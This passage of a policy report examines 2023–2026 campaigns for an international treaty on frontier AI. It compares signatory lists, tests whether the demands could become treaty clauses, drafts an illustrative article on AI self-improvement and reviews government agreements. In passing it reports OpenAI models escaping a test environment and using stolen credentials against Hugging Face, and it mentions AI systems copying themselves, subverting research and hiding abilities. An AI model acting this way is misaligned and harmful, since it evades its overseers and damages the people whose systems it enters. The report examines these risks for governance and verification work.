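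The third difference is verification, which is in some ways easier for frontier AI. Scharre and Lamberth pointed out that software makes a weapon autonomous. An inspector could examine a drone that needs an operator's command without learning that the army had a software update ready to remove that requirement. Training a frontier model, by contrast, still takes large data centres, which inspectors can find and count.

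A treaty on superintelligence would need far more verification than one on autonomous weapons. The landmine ban has no standing inspectorate. States report on their own stockpiles, and campaigners publish a yearly survey of compliance. This works fairly well because mines leave victims and craters, and because one party cheating with a few thousand mines does not undo the ban's benefit elsewhere. A ban on autonomous weapons could perhaps work the same way, with investigators collecting wreckage and records after an attack. But a single undetected violation of a superintelligence treaty could cause the catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent, so the parties would have to find it before the system was finished.

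Frontier AI campaigners therefore face a harder version of the problem that defeated the majority in Geneva. On 24 November, three days after the conference, Spoljaric asked the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia also have vetoes, to keep the conduct of war within human control (ICRC, 2026). States that want rules on autonomous weapons can write a worthwhile treaty without those two countries, but campaigners for a treaty on superintelligence need the consent of the countries most able to refuse it, whichever forum they choose.

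## Who signed which document, and who objected

Campaigners use their lists of signatories to show governments that a treaty would have broad support. The lists are hard to compare because each campaign recruited differently.

| | 2023 treaty letter | Global Call for AI Red Lines | Statement on Superintelligence | Moratorium statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date | 30 October 2023 | 22 September 2025 | 22 October 2025 | 29 September 2026 |
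| People | 12 highlighted | More than 300 | 134,015 | More than 60, counted together with organisations |
| Organisations | None highlighted | More than 90 | Signed by individuals | See above |
| Nobel and Turing winners | Yoshua Bengio | 13 | At least 5 | None highlighted |
| Former heads of state or government | None highlighted | At least 4 | Mary Robinson | None highlighted |
| Staff of AI companies | A Google DeepMind researcher, an Anthropic board member and Conjecture's chief executive | About 50 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | 2 from OpenAI and Anthropic reported at launch | None highlighted |
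| Chinese signatories | Yi Zeng | At least 8 people and 4 organisations | Not counted separately | None highlighted |
| Rights groups | None highlighted | A few, such as Paradigm Initiative | None as organisations | The core of the list |

The treaty letter's column covers only the twelve people named in PRWeb's press release, which gives no total.

Organisers' counts of laureates include people whose organisations won the prize. The Global Call for AI Red Lines advertises 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Three of the 15 on its front page are people whose organisations won the peace prize: Ahmet Üzümcü of the chemical weapons inspectorate, and Jean Jouzel and Riccardo Valentini of the UN's climate panel. Excluding them and adding Andrew Barto, a Turing Award winner who appears much further down the list, gives 13. The five Nobel laureates in Hardin's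 release for the superintelligence statement also include Beatrice Fihn, who led the anti-nuclear campaign that won the peace prize in 2017.

### The people who signed several

All but one of the twelve people highlighted in 2023, Bart Selman, also signed the Global Call. Its list of individuals also includes Tolga Bilge, the treaty letter's lead organiser, Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, and the heads of MIRI and PauseAI's American branch. Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, Mary Robinson and the economist Daron Acemoğlu signed both the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence. Adding the documents' signature totals together would therefore count many of the best-known supporters more than once.

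Each campaign reached some new people. The Global Call brought in former presidents of Colombia and Peru and a former Italian prime minister, and the superintelligence statement brought in figures from the American right. The moratorium statement came mostly from rights groups, a few of which had ties to the earlier campaigns. For example, Edetaen Ojo, who runs Media Rights Agenda, signed the Global Call before his organisation joined the demand for a moratorium.

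The Global Call also has by far the strongest visible Chinese support. Its signatories include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and its chairman, Huang Tiejun, as well as Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, and its founder, Jie Tang. Chinese research institutes seldom take public positions that their government strongly opposes, so the government probably tolerates the idea of red lines, but the signatures don't show which ones it would accept.

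### The people who signed only softer texts

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei all signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023. None of them signed the Global Call or the Statement on Superintelligence. Altman had criticised the March 2023 pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that the 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced, though it did not call for a pause.

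In July 2026 Amodei signed another mild text, "Pacing the Frontier", a statement by employees of AI companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one, with a third party to support it.

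*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from 28 July, includes 533 signatories who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. That is more than 20 times as many people from those companies as had signed the Global Call. The softer wording was surely one reason, but the employees' statement also allowed anonymous signatures, which made up almost a quarter of the total. It also appeared just after OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

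The signatories disagreed about a lot, even though the statement's request was modest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the comments that some of them published. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Signing the statement therefore did not imply support for regulation, which some signatories hoped to avoid.

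### What a signature commits an employer to

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed the Global Call. They signed as individuals, and the call asks governments, not companies, to act, so their signatures don't commit either employer to supporting a treaty on red lines or prevent it from lobbying against one.

Pachocki's case shows that a company's schedule may not reflect a senior employee's views. In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. The company had paused some of its frontier development because of the Hugging Face breach, not because of anything Pachocki had signed.

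A signature like Pachocki's can still be useful. Colleagues can cite it in internal arguments, and legislators can quote it when the company's lobbyists call a rule extreme. It also makes it harder for the signatory to change position later.

An endorsement by the company itself carries more weight. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* records that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" as companies. But Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)), and a company will rarely help write a demand that it would find painful to meet. Z.ai signed the Global Call as an organisation, which no leading American developer did, but it was endorsing a request for future rules and did not promise to observe any red line in the meantime.

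### Present harms against extinction

The best-known early criticism of the pause letter came from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots". "Stochastic Parrots" argued that large language models string together likely sequences of words without any grasp of meaning, and that ever larger models use more energy and absorb more prejudice from their training data. The pause letter cited the paper as evidence of the risks from AI with "human-competitive intelligence", although the paper had warned against attributing understanding to such systems.

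Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the Future of Life Institute's "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter on 31 March 2023. They supported some of its proposals, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They said talk of powerful digital minds distracted people from the harm companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their training data and model designs, and to take responsibility for what their products did.

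Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms was slightly overstated. The letter raised the question of whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, and it called for developers to be liable for harm. But it did not mention the low-paid people who label training data or the writers and artists whose work companies had used.

The two camps disagreed about whether language models could lead to systems that people cannot control. They also disagreed about how politicians should use their limited time, since attention to extinction would leave less for problems such as biased welfare algorithms. Critics also suspected a commercial motive, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, and may end up advising the government on how to regulate it. People worried about extinction could reply that most of the scientists who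 shared their fears had no product to sell, and that fair hiring software would help nobody if humanity went extinct.

Some campaigners tried early on to combine the two causes. On 25 October 2023, five days before the treaty letter, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter, "On Addressing Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". They asked for three US policies rather than a treaty.

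By September 2026 the factual disagreement had narrowed. AI systems were finding and exploiting software flaws by themselves, which made it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. Fight for the Future's director, Evan Greer, still distrusted the "self-interested billionaires" who ran the AI companies, but said that unregulated AI was "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". "Stochastic Parrots" expresses much the same distrust, but Greer did not conclude that the companies were exaggerating the danger.

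### Shared demands or shared words?

Greer's statement resembles the extinction camp's position more in wording than in policy. She asked Congress for strict regulation and accountability but did not propose a treaty, a halt or a compute threshold. She also wanted laws that did not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. MIRI's draft treaty would be hard to reconcile with that, since it would stop everyone, including open-source developers, from training a model above its cap.

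The September moratorium statement goes further and also calls for a halt. The American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 alongside ControlAI and PauseAI, which is further evidence of cooperation.

The documents agree most on independent oversight, liability and disclosure, and least on what regulators should stop. If a small firm sold hiring software that rejected older applicants, a rights group would want a regulator to take it off the market, but MIRI's treaty would permit it because the model is small. If a large company trained a very powerful model on properly licensed data, paid its workers well and published its design, it would satisfy much of what the 2023 "Stochastic Parrots" statement called for, but MIRI's treaty would still forbid the training run.

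Most rights groups have also not yet endorsed the moratorium. More than 200 organisations and individuals joined Access Now's *AI-accelerated warfare must stop*, which demands an end to the use of AI in military targeting. It concerns weapons already in use and has over three times as many supporters as the moratorium. MAP-AI's October letter recommended against a comprehensive treaty. Broadly, the two camps now share a set of regulatory demands. A minority of rights groups have also adopted the demand for a halt, while many others have adopted only some of the language.

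### The letters on the other side

The largest early counter-letter came from BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, in July 2023. More than 1,370 people signed it, most of them based in Britain. They said AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good "if we get critical decisions about its development and use right" (Taylor, 2023, *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*). BCS had called the proposed pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors.

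BCS was less opposed to regulation than this suggests. Its letter asked for a code of conduct, international collaboration and strong regulation. It differed mainly in what it wanted to regulate. Its chief executive, Rashik Parmar, wanted licensed professionals to build AI to internationally recognised standards, whereas ControlAI later wanted licences for the models and data centres. Licensing professionals would also benefit BCS, which awards professional qualifications. Such licensing works well in medicine, where bad doctors are a common cause of harm. It would help less if, as those warning of extinction believe, even the best engineers don't know how to control the system they are building.

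The letter's central claim is conditional, which makes it less reassuring than the headlines. Many people who fear extinction would agree that AI could be a force for good if governments and companies got the critical decisions right, but they doubt that this will happen without a treaty.

A later objection concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes a letter from the summer of 2026 that defended them as part of the open-source tradition. Anthropic did not sign it, and in its own response warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said it had never advocated banning open-weight models. A treaty with a strict compute cap would in effect ban new open-weight models above that cap, so its supporters will have to answer the developers who defend these models as well as the large companies.

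### Do open letters change anyone's mind?

Researchers have tested the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' worry that warnings of extinction distract from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in *PNAS* in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then asked how worried they were about each kind of risk. Headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried people more throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction crowd out readers' other fears, but it offers little evidence about legislators, who have to choose which bill to debate.

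The superintelligence statement was meant to publicise expert opposition, and research on other subjects suggests that such messages can work, at least partly. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments in which people read that scientists agreed about climate change, genetically modified food or vaccines. A single message raised people's estimates of the scientific consensus by about 0.55 standard deviations, but shifted their own beliefs by only 0.12. An open letter on AI would probably have less effect, because experts disagree more about whether AI threatens extinction than about whether the climate is warming, and readers may also have seen the BCS letter.

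Signatories also don't always hold the views the public associates with the document they signed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories of the pause letter and interviewed those who agreed to talk. Relatively few were mainly afraid of extinction, and many worried about the pace of competition between companies. Many did not expect a pause to happen. The interviewees may not be typical, but the comments on "Pacing the Frontier" show a similar range of motives.

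Effects on policy are harder to isolate. In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter with one of their own. They rejected some of its more alarmist statements but shared some of its concerns, and asked President Biden and the president of the European Commission to convene a summit on powerful AI. One of them, Brando Benifei, later signed the Global Call. Britain held such a summit that November, but by then ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also given governments plenty of reason to worry.

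## How far the demands become treaty clauses

A long list of signatories shows that a demand is popular, but a government's lawyers still have to work out what it would require. The table applies the clause test to the campaigners' own texts, not to what governments later made of them. "Answered" means a drafter could write the answer into a treaty article as it stands. "Partly" means someone still has to make a decision, and "open" means the text contains nothing the drafter could use.

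| Demand | Who is bound? | What is forbidden? | How is it measured? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? | How does the rule change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 treaty letter | Answered | Partly | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly |
| Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty text | Answered | Answered | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| MIRI's November 2025 agreement | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |
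| Statement on Superintelligence | Open | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Partly |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, with its notes | Answered | Partly | Open | Partly | Partly | Open |
| Rights groups' letters to the Council of Europe | Answered | Partly | Open | Open | Partly | Open |
| September 2026 moratorium statement | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Autonomous weapons campaign | Answered | Answered | Partly | Open | Open | Open |

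Some of these marks are debatable. Miotti and Wasil's text represents the proposals from ControlAI, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, although these differ a good deal. MIRI is marked "answered" on measurement because of its training limits, but its ban on research that would "significantly" increase capabilities would earn only "partly" on its own.

Most campaigners specify who would be bound and at least roughly what they want to stop. Only MIRI's researchers fully answer any of the other four questions. Measurement is the weakest column, with half its entries open, probably because people can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on how to detect it.

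An open question mattered less for the Strasbourg convention, which a committee was already drafting, than for superintelligence, on which no government was drafting a treaty.

### Does precision cost support?

The Statement on Superintelligence has by far the most signatures but does not fully answer any of the questions. Comparing it with MIRI's agreement is not a fair way to show a trade-off between signatures and detail, because anyone could sign the statement, while MIRI published its agreement as sample language for governments.

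Better evidence comes from people who considered both a vague measure and a specific one. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers were divided over red lines for AI that automates AI research, but almost all favoured greater transparency, which commits a company to much less. The sample was small and not random, since 157 of the 182 people invited did not take part.

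In the autonomous weapons talks, by contrast, support for negotiations grew around a detailed draft, though governments had helped to write it. Precise demands may therefore lose the most support when campaigners present a finished text and ask others to accept it.

### An article on self-improvement

The Global Call's example about self-replication and self-improvement is worth drafting in full because the companies it would affect already use AI for much of their research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The following article is this report's illustration, not a proposal from any campaign or government, and its numbers are placeholders.

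The article would require each party to make developers in its territory, and its own agencies, prevent any AI system from copying itself to computers that the developer does not control. It would also require each party to prohibit "AI-led development" without a permit. The term means work on a general-purpose AI model in which the use of AI plausibly raises the pace of progress to at least 1.5 times the reference rate in the annex. A developer would need a permit if the inspectors' range of estimates includes 1.5. A national authority could grant a permit for up to six months, but only after the staff responsible had explained the main changes to an independent auditor without help from AI. Developers would have to give international inspectors the records listed in the annex. The article would also apply to systems that a developer or government uses only internally. A developer in breach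 would have to stop the work and could not release or build on its results until inspectors approved. If a party did not enforce this, the other parties would have to stop supplying it with AI chips until it did. The treaty's technical body could revise the annex every six months, unless a third of the parties objected within 30 days.

#### Capability or conduct

The Global Call for AI Red Lines would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Read literally, this bans a capability. A model's weights are files, and many AI agents can copy files, so a coding agent with access to its own weights would be illegal even if it never copied them. Whether the agent has that access depends on the developer's security, which testing the model alone would not reveal.

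The illustration regulates conduct instead, so developers could keep their coding agents. It also has to allow ordinary copying, because a company that serves millions of customers runs many copies of the same model. Its first paragraph therefore applies only to copies that leave the developer's control.

The disadvantage is that a breach may be irreversible by the time anyone discovers it. The first paragraph partly addresses this by requiring developers to prevent the copying, so a company would be in breach even if its model escaped by accident. Companies would probably argue instead for a duty to take reasonable precautions. That would be fairer to a careful company, but inspectors would have to decide which precautions were reasonable.

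#### What counts as "significantly"

The closest thing to an existing definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework. One of its thresholds is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate, plausibly due in large part to automated research. The previous rate is the fastest Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much to the work.

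Even a reference to a doubling has to specify what doubles. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that the new wording could mean a doubling of either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress.

In Anthropic's example, training compute grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold gain in "effective compute". At double the pace, a year brings two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27. That is three years' worth of algorithmic gains (3 × 3 × 3) in one year, or three times the old pace.

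Researchers would have to speed up more than algorithmic progress does, because they also need computing power for their experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. In that model, if the compute doesn't increase, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration in algorithms.

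| Pace of AI progress | Yearly gain in effective compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Pace of algorithmic progress | Research labour needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 9× | 3× | Normal | 1× |
| 1.5 times | 27× | 9× | 2 times | 4× |
| Double | 81× | 27× | 3 times | 9× |

A company could therefore describe the same situation as a twofold, threefold or ninefold acceleration. Cotra estimates that a doubling at Anthropic would take about ten times as much labour, because ideas get harder to find as research speeds up. The model is crude, but it shows why a treaty would have to specify which quantity it measures.

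The illustration measures the pace of AI progress because faster progress leaves governments less time to respond. Its threshold is lower than Anthropic's, both to give regulators some warning and because crossing it leads to a permit requirement, not a ban. OpenAI's threshold is much higher. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, describes it as a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months. After seven months at that pace, a company would already have made almost three years of ordinary progress.

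*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a dividing line that is better in theory, a "recursive reproduction number" that works roughly like the one for an epidemic. When it is above 1, each improvement in AI's research ability leads to enough further progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of the research, and the process amplifies itself. This is close to what campaigners fear. A company could double its pace and remain below 1, or be above 1 while progress was still slow. But an inspector would have to estimate how hard future discoveries will be, and that estimate would be weak grounds for shutting down a laboratory.

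#### One company on both sides of the line

The pace of AI progress is hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026 and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Under a legal threshold of exactly 2, the choice of method could determine whether Anthropic was breaking the law.

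A company's own estimate has the same problem, plus a conflict of interest. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version said that exceeding 2 was plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold in July.

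On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model had not met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about the direction of the company's research. The same facts would have led to a different result under a treaty that left out the words "or expect".

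Because the estimates are uncertain, the illustration requires a permit whenever their range includes 1.5. METR's range does, so Anthropic would need one. The drawback is that most large developers would probably need permits too, including some that AI has barely accelerated. The reference rate in the Annex also has to come from the whole industry, because a company founded in 2026 has no record of its progress before AI started helping.

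#### Who may authorise

The Global Call's wording would let a company's own managers authorise the work. Bodkin and colleagues report that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the output. That person has authorised the work but may not understand it. The same paper quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

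The 2024 statement by Chinese and Western scientists, which the Global Call cites as its precedent, was stricter than the Call. It required human "approval and assistance", so a person would have to take part in the work as well as permit it. The Global Call dropped the requirement for assistance.

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to test whether the approval is meaningful. An independent examiner would pick an important piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain its design, code and execution without using AI. They would not have to explain why the resulting model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can do that reliably. If they failed, they would have to stop the work until they understood it.

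The third paragraph of the illustration is based on this idea. The audit would slow companies to roughly the speed at which their staff can follow the research, which may be its greatest benefit. But a team could understand a change perfectly and still be wrong about whether it was safe.

A national authority issues the permit. It can act faster than an international one but may favour its own country's companies. MIRI would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve a training run, which would make approval without proper scrutiny less likely.

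#### Evidence and internal use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that inspectors should be able to verify a rule if drafters can express it as measurable properties of AI models, data and code. Unauthorised copying is fairly easy to express this way because it leaves traces in network and access logs. "Significantly improving" is hard to express this way because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI, which no log records.

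Inspectors would therefore need indirect evidence. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics, and the Annex could include several of them:

- how a company divides its computing power between different activities
- what its AI systems have permission to do
- how often AI makes or influences high-stakes decisions
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research process

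They stress that no single metric is reliable and recommend reporting the more sensitive ones to governments confidentially. Bodkin and colleagues object that nobody has said what value would be too high for any of the metrics. Staff surveys are especially doubtful. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that a survey Anthropic had used in a risk report provided little evidence, partly because people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

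A test of the models themselves would be simpler. The critique of OpenAI's threshold proposes halting development when METR's "time horizon" passes two months, meaning that a model completes tasks that take a person two months half the time. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled every four months, so a measurement that was wrong by a factor of two would move the halt by only four months. This makes the trigger more robust than it first appears.

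The test may still measure the wrong thing. One researcher told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. In METR's latest results, for example, models keep improving on tasks that a computer can check, but METR's staff judged none of the AI evaluations that models designed for them to be useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A model could pass the two-month mark in programming and still be poor at choosing what to research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

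METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that outsiders can investigate a developer from the inside. The report also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. This is a problem for a treaty. A newspaper reader might accept METR's word for what the evidence showed, but the Chinese government would be less likely to, and the American government would hardly accept a similar verdict about a Chinese laboratory.

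The article also covers internal use, as does the 2026 statement from the Global Call's organisers. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems for themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* offers a precedent for covering such systems, since it requires safeguards during the development of a model with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release it.

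#### What follows a breach

Company frameworks are a poor model for penalties. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

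Anthropic has made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. That condition is convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, but it is also a good reason for a treaty, because inspectors could provide that confidence.

The sixth paragraph starts with the developer because most breaches would probably be failures of paperwork or supervision, and halting the project is enough to deal with those. Banning the use of its results removes much of the incentive to cheat, although a company would find it hard to keep its researchers from using what they had learned. The cut in chip supplies is for governments that protect their companies. It would hurt most countries but not one that makes its own chips, and a party might not want to cut off an ally.

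### Compute, capability and use

The illustration is mainly a rule about how AI is used. Drafters could instead set a compute threshold, as MIRI does, or prohibit any system that reaches a certain score on a test.

| Rule | Example | Easy to check | What escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute number | No training run above 10^24 FLOP | How many chips a site has and how long they run | Better algorithms, and research that needs no large training run |
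| Tested capability | No system with a time horizon above two months | The score, if testers have full access | Skills the test misses, and systems that hide their abilities |
| Prohibited use | No AI-led development without a permit | Permissions and logs at sites that inspectors know about | Secret use, and equally dangerous work by people |

Suppose a company sets thousands of AI agents to work on training methods, and they find one that needs only a tenth of the usual compute. The company then trains a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP that performs as well as an older model trained with 5 × 10^24. The run is legal because it uses half the compute the cap allows. Regulators could lower the cap, but only after learning about the discovery.

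A capability test could catch the new model regardless of what the company spent on it, but only after the company had built it and possibly used it for research.

Of the three rules, only the rule on use would apply before the agents started work. It depends on inspectors knowing what the agents are doing, but a data centre that runs research agents looks much the same from outside as one that answers customers' questions. If human researchers had found the same method by themselves, the company would not have needed a permit, even though the resulting model would be just as powerful.

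Some recent proposals limit what goes into AI research, which avoids the need to measure its acceleration. Bodkin and colleagues mention a cap on the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities and a compulsory delay before they may use a new model for AI research. An inspector could check the delay by looking at when staff and agents first gained access to the model, which is much easier than estimating what progress would have been without the model. But a delay would hold back each generation of models only by a fixed time, however fast the research became afterwards.

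The three kinds of rule work better together. Scholefield and colleagues cite Heim and Koessler, who regard training compute as an "initial filter" for finding models that need closer attention. A treaty could use compute to decide which companies to inspect, tests to decide which of their models are dangerous, and permits to control what they do with those models. This would also keep small firms out of the system. Scher and Thiergart expect verification to be much easier if only the most capable systems matter. But they assume that a government might spend billions of dollars trying to defeat verification. A combination of rules gives such a government more places to look for a weakness.

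### Should campaigners leave the details to diplomats?

Several campaigns have deliberately left choices like these to governments, which is a reasonable approach. A campaign that insists on a figure such as 1.5 or 10^24 could lose the support of a government that would have accepted the principle and negotiated a workable number later. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the most detailed text, think the parties should draft the actual agreement themselves with expert advice, and suggest that many of the numbers may not belong in it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, left the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA.

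The opposing view is that a demand without definitions lets governments sign a treaty without committing to anything. They could all sign a ban on AI that "significantly" improves itself, and each could decide that its own companies' research was not significant. Roughly this has already happened with UNESCO's recommendation against mass surveillance.

Negotiators would also struggle to find national rules to build on in the areas where the potential harm is greatest, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). It found that where these jurisdictions prohibit anything, they mostly prohibit uses, whereas the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities. Company frameworks could fill some of the gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces them to the promises that 16 developers made at the Seoul summit, and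 describes thresholds and red lines as an emerging area of research. If campaigners leave these terms undefined, negotiators may therefore adopt definitions written by the companies that the treaty is meant to regulate.

The best compromise is probably for campaigners to leave the thresholds open but specify what they should measure and who should measure it. Those two choices largely determine what a rule on self-improvement would mean in practice. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below 2, and METR's in November was about 2. A treaty that let METR decide would have treated Anthropic differently from one that let the company judge itself, even with the same threshold.

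## What governments had agreed by December 2026

By early December 2026, no group of governments had agreed to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI. Governments had issued many statements about it, most of them since September. Some came closer to the campaigners' demands than anything governments had said before, but none created a legal duty to limit AI.

### The Global Call's timetable

The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. The first of several steps it proposed was for states to endorse some red lines at the AI summit in India in February, but they do not appear to have done so. After the summit, Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was "drifting into a void". CeSIA, one of the Call's organisers, titled a newsletter "Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI" (translated from French), referring to the summit's seven themes.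 In his keynote, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for $3 billion to build AI capacity in developing countries (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*).

The organisers also hoped that the UN's new scientific panel would advise on which red lines were technically clear and verifiable. The panel's first report contained no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence. The co-chairs are Maria Ressa, who had announced the Global Call at the UN, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed it. Omitting recommendations probably helps the panel's credibility, but it left diplomats without the advice the campaign's plan relied on. The panel's next briefs will cover the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments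 work.

Red lines came up at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Guterres named them as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports calls for "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines" at a session on human rights. At a side event run by two digital-rights coalitions and the UN human rights office, participants wanted bans or moratoria on AI fundamentally incompatible with human rights (Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*).

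But the ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia who chaired the dialogue left red lines out of their four areas of "emerging convergence". UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists these as AI's promise for development, the gaps in countries' capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The third is the closest to a red line, but it prohibits nothing and states only that human rights "must be considered" throughout a system's life.

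The consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, help to explain this. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, so red lines were most popular outside governments, among groups that cannot sign a treaty.

The dialogue drew delegations from 163 countries, including more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends the mandate, that session will be campaigners' last chance to get red lines into the dialogue's conclusions.

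### A divided vote at the General Assembly

The last step in the plan was either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by ministers that would start them. The Assembly considered a resolution on AI governance that autumn, but it came from Russia and had a different purpose.

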